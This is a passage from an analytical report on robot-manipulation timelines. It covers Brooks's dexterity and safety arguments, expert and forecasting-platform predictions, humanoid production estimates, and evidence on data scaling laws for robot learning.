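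Brooks also thinks these companies are training robots to learn the wrong thing. The usual goal is a policy, a rule that turns current sensor readings into the robot's next action. He suspects that people doing fiddly tasks follow a plan and adjust it by touch as they go. Someone hunting for keys in a bag has a sequence of steps in mind and changes the next step based on what they feel. A robot would have to learn both the plans and how touch should change them. Brooks expects this to take years of research, then years to reach a solid lab demonstration, then more years to reach a product.

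### Objections to Brooks's argument

One good objection, raised by a reader under the essay, is that sceptics had used the same reasoning about language. They said that a machine could not learn what "hot" means from text alone, and language models went on to use the word perfectly well. Brooks himself admits in the essay that these models succeeded without the experience of the world that almost everybody had thought necessary. Perhaps enough video will do the same for robot hands. The comparison is imperfect because video contains no examples of the forces a hand has to produce, whereas a language model's training text contains examples of exactly the right output.

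The match experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. The woman still lit the match in about half a minute, with no practice at working numb. Another reader observed that she had learned the task with touch and then lost it, whereas a robot that never had touch could learn to rely on other signals from the start. Brooks replied that he did not object to other kinds of sensor and was only denying that ordinary cameras would be enough. That claim is much narrower than the essay's title, and it does not rule out a robot that measures force at its joints. In answer to a different comment, though, he insisted that some of the sensing has to be in the skin.

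A third reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing demands, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag and pick out the right object without looking. His answer seems correct, but it also shows that he is judging robots against the full range of human handwork, and many paid jobs need much less. Physical Intelligence's espresso robot, for example, learned to press coffee grounds gently without anything close to a thousand touch receptors per fingertip.

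The π0 policy already plans a little, because it computes a chunk of movements at a time. But it carries out at least half a second of each chunk before it takes in new images. If a cup starts to slip in the meantime, π0 has no touch signal to change the plan, which is what Brooks complained about.

### Robot hands since his forecast

Brooks first put a date on his view in March 2025, six months before the essay. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) repeats his prediction that the dexterity of robots fit for deployment "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", but adds that dexterity may still improve markedly in that time. He was confident that companies had the wrong data and were learning the wrong thing, and less confident in his argument that learning might be the wrong approach altogether. He also complained that humanoid makers had shown no real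 use of multiple fingers, such as handling several small objects at once in one hand.

In May 2026 the start-up Genesis AI released a video that addresses part of this complaint. In it, the company's robot hand cracks eggs, wraps electrical tape around wires, separates stacked cups and solves a Rubik's cube. Koetsier reports in *These Robot Hands Can Literally Make You An Egg Scramble Breakfast* that the hand is supposedly autonomous and that the footage runs at normal speed. Taping a wire is much harder than folding a towel, because the tape sticks to whatever it touches and has to stay under tension.

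A video can't show how often the hand fails. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that viewers may be watching the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't yet handle. Brooks was also predicting what companies would deploy, and a video doesn't show whether a hand can last through a year of shifts. He says in the September essay that no one has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use, which is why most robots still have two-fingered grippers or suction cups.

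Eka's arm raises a subtler problem for Brooks. The company calls its system a "vision force action" model, and Agrawal has long argued that robots should control how hard they push as well as where they move. "Really, manipulation—the way we interact with the physical world—is through forces," he says in *Force-Centric Dexterous Robotic Manipulation with MIT CSAIL Associate Professor Pulkit Agrawal* (Woods, 2025). Brooks agrees, and his essay singles out a device from Agrawal's laboratory as a step in the right direction. The wearer puts a hand into a kind of glove with a robot hand fixed alongside it, and moves the robot's fingers by moving their own. The robot hand records touch, and the wearer feels the resistance at its joints. So the research most likely to prove Brooks's date too late is consistent with his diagnosis of what robots lack.

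Brooks expects a long wait because new technology generally takes a long time to develop and spread. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, a post from the summer of 2026, he estimates that a new research idea needs 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread, hardware takes longer, and reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years. On this account, even if the new robot hands are as good as they look, they have completed only the research stage, and people would still do most manual work until the second half of the century.

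The word "pathetic" will make Brooks's prediction hard to score. Many households would want a robot that could load dishwashers, wipe tables and put away shopping, even if its plain gripper were pathetic compared with a human hand. Brooks also stands by his 2018 forecast that dexterous robot hands will be generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040 ("I hope!"). Both forecasts can be right only if "dexterous" in the 2018 forecast means well short of human dexterity.

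### Whether walking robots can be safe near people

Brooks's other objection applies only to robots with legs. People walk with springy tendons that store energy at each step and return it at the next. Today's humanoids are stiff and balance by driving powerful motors hard whenever they begin to tip. If the robot recovers, the extra energy passes through its feet into the floor within a few hundred milliseconds, but if it falls, its metal legs are still swinging fast and hit whatever is nearby.

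Walking humanoids become much more dangerous as they get bigger. If proportions stay the same, a robot's mass grows with the cube of its height, so one twice as tall weighs eight times as much. Brooks estimates that its motors must put in eight times the energy to keep it upright. If it falls, it lands with sixteen times the energy, because the heavier body also drops from twice the height. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot.

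The usual safety measures don't work well for robots that have to balance. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a balancing robot that loses power can fall on the person who pressed the button. Several companies have turned to lighter robots, which are safer but can't carry much or support an old person getting out of bed. Elderly care is one of the main reasons people give for building humanoids, but in the summer of 2026 Brooks wrote that nobody had yet shown a robot that could reliably help with even one care task.

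Agility Robotics, which makes a walking warehouse robot called Digit, is more hopeful. Someone who appears to work at the company commented under the September essay that motors can now imitate the springs in the legs of earlier Digits. In the meantime, a factory can keep the robot in a fenced area, as it would any other industrial machine. The commenter called a 24-month plan for a robot that can safely leave the fence in industrial settings "conservative". Brooks, who had once been much too close to a Digit when it fell over, replied that all timelines seem conservative until they are missed.

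A humanoid behind a fence can still do paid work, and a robot foundation model can control a robot without legs. Physical Intelligence trains its models mostly on arms fixed to tables or wheeled bases. The walking problem could therefore delay humanoids in homes and hospitals for years without delaying other robots there. Brooks predicts that within 15 years there will be many robots with wheels, grippers and one to three arms, and that people will still call them humanoids.

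### Doubts from LeCun and Hurst

Some researchers think that more data of any kind is the wrong solution. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an October MIT Technology Review article, "AI breakthroughs in robotics won't change your life any time soon", in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that methods that succeeded with language do not work for robots. At Davos in January, he had said that no humanoid maker knows how to make its robots intelligent enough for useful work. Jonathan Hurst of Agility calls the belief that more training data will solve the problem fundamentally flawed.

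Their claim is stronger than Goldberg's, since he accepts that enough data would eventually work. The evidence for it is that current models do well on tasks they have practised and are very likely to fail on others. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 is a weaker exception than it first seemed. It nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, which the company initially thought it hadn't been trained to do, but staff later found small amounts of relevant training data. Even so, a model that can nearly do a task after very few examples is better than one that needs thousands, and π0.7's laundry folding on a new type of robot is separate evidence that it can generalise. LeCun's remark at Davos was about humanoids and can't be extended to all robots, because some already pack orders for paying customers.

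Hurst's own company, Agility, makes some of the few humanoid robots with real jobs, and they do simple work such as moving bins. He estimates that robots won't do useful work in homes for another 10 years, or until about 2036. His estimate deserves some weight because he would gain from an earlier date, although his company sells to warehouses and so loses little by saying that home robots are far off.

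## What surveys, forecasting platforms and market analysts expect

Levine, Goldberg, Brooks and Hurst each gave a personal view, and all four have their own robot companies. Combining many people's forecasts reduces the influence of any one person's stake, and a group forecast usually comes with a sample size and a fixed question. But the questions rarely match any of the four milestones, and answers have shifted by decades when the wording changed.

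### What AI researchers expected in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports what is probably the largest survey of AI researchers. The 2,778 respondents had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. The paper appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the respondents answered in October 2023, only three months after Google announced RT-2.

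The survey covered 39 tasks. Each respondent judged four of them, which gave about 250 estimates per task. A task counted as feasible once a well-funded and well-staffed lab could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not any lab chose to. Respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the team fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. On the averaged curve, folding laundry had at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years (by 2033). Wiring a house was one of the few tasks that respondents expected to take longer.

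Robots already fold clothes at a San Francisco laundromat with some remote help, so they seem likely to reach the survey's laundry-folding milestone on time. But the survey asked what a well-funded lab could build, which may come years before a robot that a laundry could afford.

Grace and colleagues also asked about all human work. The combined answer from 1,714 respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, 774 respondents gave a combined 50% date of 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time, yet the two dates are 69 years apart.

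The team doesn't know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ so much. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Picturing particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't specific to one sample.

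The question format also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave probabilities for years the team had chosen. For machines that can do every task, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's.

Both dates cover more than robots. Machines that can do every task can also do most manual work, so 2047 and 2116 serve only as outer limits for the fourth milestone, and they are too far apart to be much use. The survey drew its respondents from general AI venues and no robotics conferences, so it probably included few people who work with robots every day. Compared with the 2016 respondents, they expected machines to replace AI researchers sooner, but truck drivers and surgeons, whose jobs are partly physical, later.

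GESDA's *Robotics and Embodied Intelligence*, an undated summary from a Geneva foundation that consults scientists about coming technologies, estimates that major breakthroughs in robot hardware are 15 years away and that the study of how people and robots interact will mature in half that time. Neither estimate is a forecast of when robots will do useful work, since some customers already pay for robots with today's hardware.

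### The expert panel and its definition of general AI

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds of a survey that puts new questions to a standing group every month. These rounds drew on 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. The experts forecast what share of American ride-hailing trips would be driverless in 2030 (the median was 20%), how the number of blue-collar jobs would change, and how many panel members would consider "limited embodiment / robotics" a serious weakness of AI by 2030. None of these forecasts gives a date for when robots will become useful.

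The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel has since devoted a round to robotics. The paper covers a later round, held in April and May 2026, which produced a date for artificial general intelligence but defined it without physical work. Under that definition, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

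The median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates assume that general AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. For someone who held exactly these views, the overall chance would reach 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

An earlier question did mention household robots. It described three scenarios for 2030, and even in the "slow progress" one, robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though they are slower than most people and need a consistent environment and occasional guidance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a forum post from November 2025, objects that respondents who expected less had no option to choose, and that the wording might have raised everyone's expectations. One of the panel's organisers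 replied that respondents had to pick the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

The critic also pointed out that respondents were predicting how many panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. The 28% they gave to slow progress was therefore an expected share of votes, and the institute corrected its report, which had called it a probability. The figure is very little help in predicting household robots, because the same scenarios also covered novels, software and scientific research. A panelist could expect slow progress overall and still expect excellent robots.

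### What forecasting websites expect of robots

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from volunteers, expect general AI much sooner. In November 2025, the forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* was March 2033, 17 years before the panel's median. But the Metaculus definition, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, also requires "general robotic capabilities", and this should make the date later. Other parts of the definition are easier to meet, since a single pass of a two-hour conversation test is enough, but the gap probably also reflects differences between the two groups of forecasters.

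One of several Metaculus questions about robots is whether a company will sell a "general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks via video" for less than $20,000 before 2030. In July 2026, 112 forecasters put the chance at 74%, up from 45% the previous October. The reasons listed for a high figure include Physical Intelligence's π0.7 and the fact that many robots already cost less than $20,000. If price is no longer an obstacle, the forecast is mainly about whether robots will be able to learn new tasks from video.

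This question doesn't measure any of the four milestones. It comes closest to quick transfer, because a robot that learned a job from a video would need little new data. But its wording sets no standard for how well the robot must do the new task, how many tasks it must learn, or whether anyone would pay for the result. A robot that watched someone make a bed and then made it badly might count. The forecasters also list "resolution criteria uncertainties" as a reason to raise the probability, so part of the 74% may reflect an expectation of lenient judging.

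Two forecasting questions come closer to the milestone of a robot running a home unaided. In October 2025, 53 Metaculus forecasters expected "a reliable and general household robot" in August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038. Ranges on the site normally cover the middle half of the combined forecast, which would imply roughly a 30% chance before 2030. Two months later, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, stood at 49%, nearly 20 percentage points higher for almost the same wording. Both questions are about when somebody will develop such a robot, and a developer could show one doing chores reliably well before any robot had run a home for months without help.

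In June 2026, 19 forecasters on Metaculus expected commercially available robots to be able to build a personal computer on their own by August 2030. The parts are standardised, but the robot would have to position several of them to within about a millimetre. Such a robot would be hard to reconcile with Brooks's prediction that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" beyond 2036.

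In December 2026, 16 forecasters on Metaculus expected general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house on their own by August 2032. The other group expected a reliable household robot in the same month, although building a house seems much harder than cleaning one. The two forecasts were made more than a year apart, and with only 16 forecasters, a few optimists can move the date by years. Another 18 people expected robots to meet 3.77 of the listed criteria for wide use in American homes before 2033, but that number can't be converted into a date for any milestone.

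### Analysts' forecasts of humanoid shipments

Banks usually forecast how many robots companies will sell. *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Bank of America expects companies to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. The bank expects 3 billion to be in use by 2060, 62% of them in homes. Morgan Stanley has forecast nearly a billion humanoids by 2050.

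These long-range figures depend on growth continuing for decades after 2030. To reach 3 billion by 2060, manufacturers would have to make an average of 100 million humanoids a year for thirty years, not counting replacements for any that wore out. That average is more than eighty times Bank of America's own figure for 2030.

The bank's main argument is demographic. Populations are ageing, employers can't find enough workers, and wages are rising, so a humanoid could be worth buying before it matches a person's abilities. This explains why employers would want humanoids, but it doesn't show that the robots will be good enough. Employers have needed workers for years, yet Deloitte finds that annual sales of industrial robots have stayed at roughly 500,000 since 2021, though it thinks they could double by 2030. In *Automation and the Future of Work*, the International Federation of Robotics,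 the industry's trade association, describes humanoid sales so far as "very limited" and says the marketing often promises more than the technology delivers. The federation's members include makers of conventional robots, who have an interest in playing down humanoids.

Metaculus forecasters have been more optimistic than Bank of America about sales before 2031. In October 2025, 23 forecasters on the question *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected companies to sell 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031. If the shipments Bank of America forecasts grow at a steady rate between its two dates, they total only about 2.4 million from 2026 to 2030 for all uses. The bank also expects factories and warehouses to take most of the early robots, and Lichtenberg places household humanoids in the 2040s.

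### How fast factories could build robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates how quickly factories run by ordinary people could produce robots if robots suddenly became able to do most manual tasks. It doesn't predict when that breakthrough will happen.

Manufacturers made an estimated 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and output had been doubling every six months. This trend may be unreliable because it starts from such a small base. Manufacturers also made 570,000 robotic arms that year, but that market is mature and its output doubles only about every eight years.

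Denain and Rivière looked at wars to see how much a surge in demand can speed up production. The table shows the factor by which output multiplied each year before and after demand surged. The last column is the second factor divided by the first.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
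| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, which leaves out rubber at the top and drones at the bottom. They then imagine that demand for humanoids surges at the end of 2027, when they assume factories are making 200,000 a year and output is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5 times a year. The surge would multiply this growth rate by 1.4 to 2.2, raising it to between 3.5 and 5.5 times a year. After three years, factories would be making between 200,000 × 3.5³, or about 9 million, and 200,000 × 5.5³, or about 33 million, humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière round this to 10–30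 million.

The wars may be a poor guide in either direction. Robots that could replace most manual workers would attract far more money than any product in the table, but wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks.

Denain and Rivière therefore also made a bottom-up estimate from factories and parts. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant, however, can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

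The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers, one of the main types, each year. A fairly simple humanoid needs six, so even if all of them went into humanoids, there would be enough for only 500,000 robots a year. Dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current design has roughly 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and if other companies copied it, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. The better hands that Brooks considers necessary could therefore slow production, at least until suppliers expand.

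Allowing for these limits, Denain and Rivière consider a rate of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027. They consider 5–10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Bank of America's forecast of 1.2 million is below all of these figures. Factories could probably meet that forecast if humanoids became really useful by 2027, so the main doubt is whether enough customers will have a use for the robots.

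The study also suggests that automating most manual work would take years after a breakthrough. Ten million humanoids that each replaced three workers, one on each shift, would do the work of 30 million people, but billions of people do physical work. Even if robots could do most manual jobs in 2027, people would still be doing nearly all of them in 2030. The estimates don't account for robots helping to build more robots, which could speed up automation once there are enough of them.

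### Why units shipped do not measure work done

The amount of work a group of robots does depends on how many there are, how long they work, how fast they are compared with a person, and how much of the job they do without help:

work done = robots × hours × relative speed × share done without help.

Suppose that 10,000 humanoids each work two hours a day at half a person's speed, and remote operators do half of the work. Together they save 5,000 hours of human labour a day. If 1,000 robots each work 16 hours a day at 80% of a person's speed, and remote operators do 5% of the work, they save about 12,000 hours. A shipment forecast would show ten times as many robots in the first case, even though they save less than half as much labour.

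According to Denain and Rivière, most buyers now want humanoids for research or marketing. Unit counts therefore don't measure useful work, since a robot that greets visitors at a trade fair counts the same as one that moves bins all night. Production can also grow faster than usefulness when governments and investors expect a breakthrough. In December 2026, 31 forecasters on Metaculus gave an 80% chance that some state or organisation would launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031.

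Counting every kind of robot doesn't help much either, because most of the roughly 33 million wheeled robots made in 2025 were vacuum cleaners, which can't do tasks such as laundry. Humanoid forecasts can also miss useful work, because they leave out the table-mounted and wheeled arms on which Physical Intelligence mostly trains its models. If those arms became common in warehouses and laundries but humanoids did not, robots could be doing a great deal of paid work even though Bank of America's forecast was wrong.

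## Whether more training data brings predictable gains

Levine and Goldberg both expect robots to improve as companies record more data, while Brooks doubts that more of the current kind of data will help much. Developers of language models can estimate how much a model will improve before they pay for a larger training run, because its error falls along a smooth curve as data, model size and computation grow. The formula fitted to this curve is called a scaling law. If robots follow one too, a company could estimate how many hours of recordings would make a robot good enough to sell. Several teams have tested this since late 2025, and most found steady gains, but their results differ on how fast the gains come and whether they level off. It is also unclear whether the teams measured what customers pay for.

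### How a power law works

Most scaling laws are power laws:

error = A × N^(−a),

where N is the amount of data, A is a constant, and the exponent a sets how fast the error falls. To halve the error, a team must multiply its data by 2^(1/a), however much it already has.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, fitted power laws to how the failure rate of a simulated arm pushing a peg into a hole falls with more training data. The exponent was 0.72 when the hole left 10 mm of clearance and 0.19 when it left 4 mm. To halve its failures, a team with 1,000 demonstrations would need about 2,600 in the first case and 38,000 in the second. To halve them again, it would need about 6,900 or 1.5 million. A company could afford to solve only the 10 mm problem by collecting data.

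Some fits add a floor, error = E + A × N^(−a), where E is the error that remains no matter how much data the team collects. Curves with and without a floor look alike until the error gets close to E.

Teams also measure different errors. Prediction error is the easiest to measure because no robot has to move. Researchers hold back some recordings from training, show the model the images, and compare its predicted movements with those of the person who made the recording. Testing success in simulation takes a working simulator, and testing it on real robots takes people to reset the scene after every attempt. Prediction error can mislead in both directions. If the person reached to the left of a mug and the model goes right, the error is large although the robot would succeed. A grip that is two millimetres off produces a tiny error but may make the robot drop a glass.

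### Gains on real robots

In 2024, Lin and colleagues separately varied the number of environments, objects and demonstrations used in training. According to Xu and colleagues, who consider it the most systematic study of its kind, performance in new environments and with new objects followed a power law in the number of environments and objects in the training data. Adding variety helped far more than recording extra demonstrations in the same setting. Lin's team also found that prediction error did not reliably predict success. But each experiment covered only one category of object, so the results didn't show how a general model would perform.

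The electronics company Xiaomi has since run such a test on a general model. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a VLA trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers, made in homes, shops, factories and offices. To save computation, the scaling test used about 20,000 of those hours, and subsets an eighth, a quarter and half that size. The team then trained each resulting model on the same robot data and tested it on storing shoes, packing a bag, and tidying a table and a sofa. The models had been trained on these tasks, but not in those rooms or with those objects.

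The robot succeeded 26% of the time when its model was trained without any gripper recordings. Training on an eighth of the recordings (2,500 hours) raised this to 53%, half of them to 69% and all of them to 75%. Prediction error also fell as the data grew, so in this test lower error went with a higher success rate.

The failure rates with gripper data were therefore 47%, 31% and 25%, which fit a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. At that rate, halving the failures takes ten times as much data. Cutting them from 25% to 1% would take roughly 40,000 times as much, or about 100,000 robot-years, which is close to Goldberg's data gap. Three points can't establish an exponent, and nobody would try to reach 1% by adding data alone. Doubling the size of the model raised success to 79% with no new data, and companies also fine-tune robots for each job. Still, a robot can improve steadily with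 broad training and fail too often to be dependable.

*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published by the start-up Generalist AI in November 2025, had already reported a power law for a model trained on a larger dataset, 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and workplaces. After fine-tuning, prediction error fell as the amount of broad training increased in all 16 groups of tasks, which included building with Lego and packing fast food. In blind comparisons on real robots, more broad training also led to more successes, even with only 5.6 hours of task-specific data. The best results, up to 99% in some cases, also required more than 550 hours of task-specific data. The company uses the power law to tell partners how much data a job will need, but the law gives only the expected prediction error. Finding the corresponding success rate still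 requires testing a robot.

Video of people helps too. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) kept the robot data, the model and the number of training steps fixed, and added first-person human video in four equal increments, from none to 7,831 hours. Success on four real-robot tasks rose with each increment. If the video had made no difference, the five scores would have landed in rising order by chance only about once in 120 times.

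Dyna Robotics took this approach furthest, with over a million hours of first-person video. In August, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced that performance improves "smoothly and predictably with every added hour of human data". *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, in the newsletter topicqueue, reports that after further training on robot data, average success on 14 tasks was 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million.

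The average doesn't show how suddenly robots improved at one task. Robots trained on up to 100,000 hours of video never turned a key in a lockbox, but those trained on a million hours succeeded 90% of the time. If this was one of the 14 tasks and all of them count equally, it accounts for more than six of the last eight points gained in the average. A customer usually wants one particular job done, and nobody could have predicted from the average when robots would learn to turn the key.

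Xiaomi nearly halved its failures with eight times the data, while Dyna needed a thousand times the data to cut failures from 80% to 47%. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different. But an hour of gripper recordings may well be more useful than an hour of bare-hand recordings, because a hand-held gripper moves much more like a robot's gripper than a bare hand does.

In *Choose What to Manipulate*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) recorded 6,400 demonstrations of four real tasks, such as pouring water and fetching a drink, and marked the target object in each image with a box. Training on more kinds of object raised the robot's score, but by less each time, and the fitted curve approaches a ceiling. The best policy reached about 85% success. The gains may have levelled off because the policies were small and specialised, rather than because of a general limit on the value of data.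 Generalist AI found that its models with a billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data, while those with six or seven billion kept improving, so a team that sees a plateau may only need a larger model.

### When prediction error is a good guide

Dyna's results show how loosely prediction error and success on real robots can be linked. On human video held back from training, the company's fitted exponent for prediction error was only 0.018, which means that a thousand times more data cut the error by about 12%. Over the same range, success on real robots more than doubled. A small improvement in prediction can evidently matter a great deal, but nobody can calculate the gain in robot success from the drop in prediction error.

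Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) examined this link most closely in *RoboJEPA*. The team, mostly at Meta, trained world models, which predict how the robot's camera view will change after a given movement. To choose a movement, the software tests many sequences of movements in the model and picks the one whose predicted result looks most like a photograph of the goal. The robot makes the first movement in that sequence, and the process repeats.

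The team built models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted their error to the computation C used in training:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C).

The exponent in this formula changes as C grows, whereas in an ordinary power law it is fixed. The team fitted the formula to models of up to 2 billion parameters and used it to predict the errors of the two larger models. On recordings from a real robot, its predictions were off by less than a third as much as those of an ordinary power law. This is good evidence that researchers can predict the benefit of more computation, but it doesn't show the benefit of more data, because every model trained on the same recordings. The largest models' errors were already close to the floor E, so Zholus and colleagues think further progress will probably require larger and more varied datasets.

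In a simulated kitchen, models with lower error were better at moving the gripper to a chosen position. This didn't hold when the robot had to reach around an obstacle, where a model with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion. The team traced this to training the models to predict only two steps ahead on their own. When they extended this to ten steps, success again rose with computation. No model could push an object to a target until training reached about 10²² operations, which was another sudden jump that a smooth error curve wouldn't have shown.

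On a real arm, the 8-billion-parameter model grasped objects in 67% of attempts, lifted them in 50%, and picked them up and placed them in 27%. The rates for the model half its size were 60%, 30% and 21%. Prediction error can therefore help a team choose between similar models, if the team tests predictions as far ahead as the job requires.

For more data to bring predictable gains, datasets also have to record the same movement in comparable ways. One dataset may measure the gripper's position from the robot's base and another from somewhere else. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, tests how such differences affect scaling. Alibaba trained models on between 1% and 100% of a collection of about 38,100 hours, then measured prediction error on 154 tasks that were not in the collection. When it simply listed each robot's numbers and filled the gaps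 with zeros, the error for gripper movements was high and erratic.

The error fell steadily only after the researchers gave each kind of number a fixed place in a list of 80. It was lowest on average when they also described the gripper's movement from the camera's point of view, so that motions that look alike got similar numbers. On a real arm, this shared format raised the success rate from 7.5% to 55% on four tasks that nobody had demonstrated on that arm.

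The team then fine-tuned the models and tested them in simulation. When lighting, clutter, background and table height all changed at once, success rose steadily with the amount of data, reaching 50% or 57% depending on how the software controlled the arm. In familiar scenes there was no clear trend, so researchers who tested only there might have concluded that the extra data did not help.

### Why precise work needs so much more data

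Many factory jobs happen in one place with the same parts every time, so a robot there needs accuracy more than variety. Xu and colleagues studied how much data accuracy takes by training over 100 models in simulation. For the peg task, they found that the number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate depends on the clearance P as

log N = m / (P − c) + n,

where m and n are constants and c is the tightest clearance that the system could manage with any amount of data. As P approaches c, the fraction grows without limit and N explodes. For the basic set-up, c was 2.35 mm. The table shows what the formula implies for 90% success. It takes the logarithm to base 2, which the paper doesn't specify but which makes its fitted constants agree with each other.

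| Clearance around the peg | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---:|---:|
| 10 mm | about 2,300 |
| 7 mm | about 12,000 |
| 5 mm | about 300,000 |
| 4 mm | about 28 million |

The last two rows go far beyond the few thousand demonstrations in the experiments, so they only indicate how steep the curve is. The team also did only one training run for each combination of clearance and data size, and tested no real robots. But results on real arms show a similar pattern. Alibaba's model stacked three blocks in all five attempts but fitted a disc into a slot in only two of five. On another robot, with 20 demonstrations of the job, it failed to insert a screw in all ten attempts.

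Engineers can change the limit c, which depends on the system. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it from 2.35 to 3.85 mm, which would make a 4 mm clearance almost unachievable. Better demonstrations lowered it to 1.27 mm. The original demonstrations came from a program that stopped at the hole to straighten the peg, so nearly identical images were paired with different movements, which left the model no clear movement to copy. A more direct program failed about half the time at 5 mm, but its successful attempts made clearer examples.

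These results support part of Brooks's argument, since no realistic amount of extra data would have made up for the missing camera. The team didn't test touch, so the results don't show that a robot needs it. They also apply only to robots that learn by imitation. Robots that practise by trial and error, as Physical Intelligence's espresso robot did, might reach the same accuracy with less data.

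### How much data companies have

Datasets have grown quickly. In February 2026, *DreamDojo* (2026) introduced 44,000 hours of first-person video as the largest collection yet for training world models. Six months later, Dyna announced more than twenty times as much. Generalist AI has expanded its dataset to half a million hours for its next model, GEN-1, which the company says "does not solve all tasks". To make the sizes comparable, the table converts hours into robot-years, even for data collected without a robot.

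| Type of data | Dataset | Hours | Robot-years |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Video of people | Dyna Robotics | over 1,000,000 | 114 |
| Video of people, with hand tracking | NVIDIA's open release | 100,000 | 11 |
| Video of people | *DreamDojo* | 44,000 | 5 |
| Collection devices and robots | Generalist AI, GEN-1 | 500,000 | 57 |
| Hand-held grippers | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | over 100,000 | 11 |
| Robots at work, sorting parcels | Ambi Robotics | about 193,000 | 22 |
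| Robots, recorded for training | Physical Intelligence, π0 | about 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Robots, recorded for training | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | over 7,200 | 0.8 |
| Public robot recordings, some simulated | Zholus and colleagues | 6,692 | 0.8 |
| Mixed, mostly synthetic | *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* | about 38,100 | 4.3 |

The largest datasets contain few or no robots. Companies that record general-purpose robots for training have each published totals of only about one robot-year, although they may have more data. Even Dyna's million hours is about a thousandth of the 100,000 years in Goldberg's comparison.

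Totals can also include the same experience many times. Alibaba's researchers started with 1,933 hours of human video, erased the hands and drew in 15 kinds of robot arm, which produced 24,808 hours. Without these copies, the collection comes to about 13,400 hours, more than a quarter of it simulated. The copies helped modestly in the hardest simulated setting, where the success rate was 54.7% with robot data alone, 55.0% with the original video added and 58.7% with the altered video added instead. But 15 versions of one towel-folding video add much less variety than videos of 15 people folding different towels.

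### Which data to collect

A company with a budget for 10,000 hours of training data could record one task in a thousand kitchens or many different tasks in a single kitchen. But Levine points out that nobody yet knows which kinds of data make a robot more robust and which make it faster. So the company can't tell which improvements its money will buy, even if the robot's average error falls predictably as the data increases.

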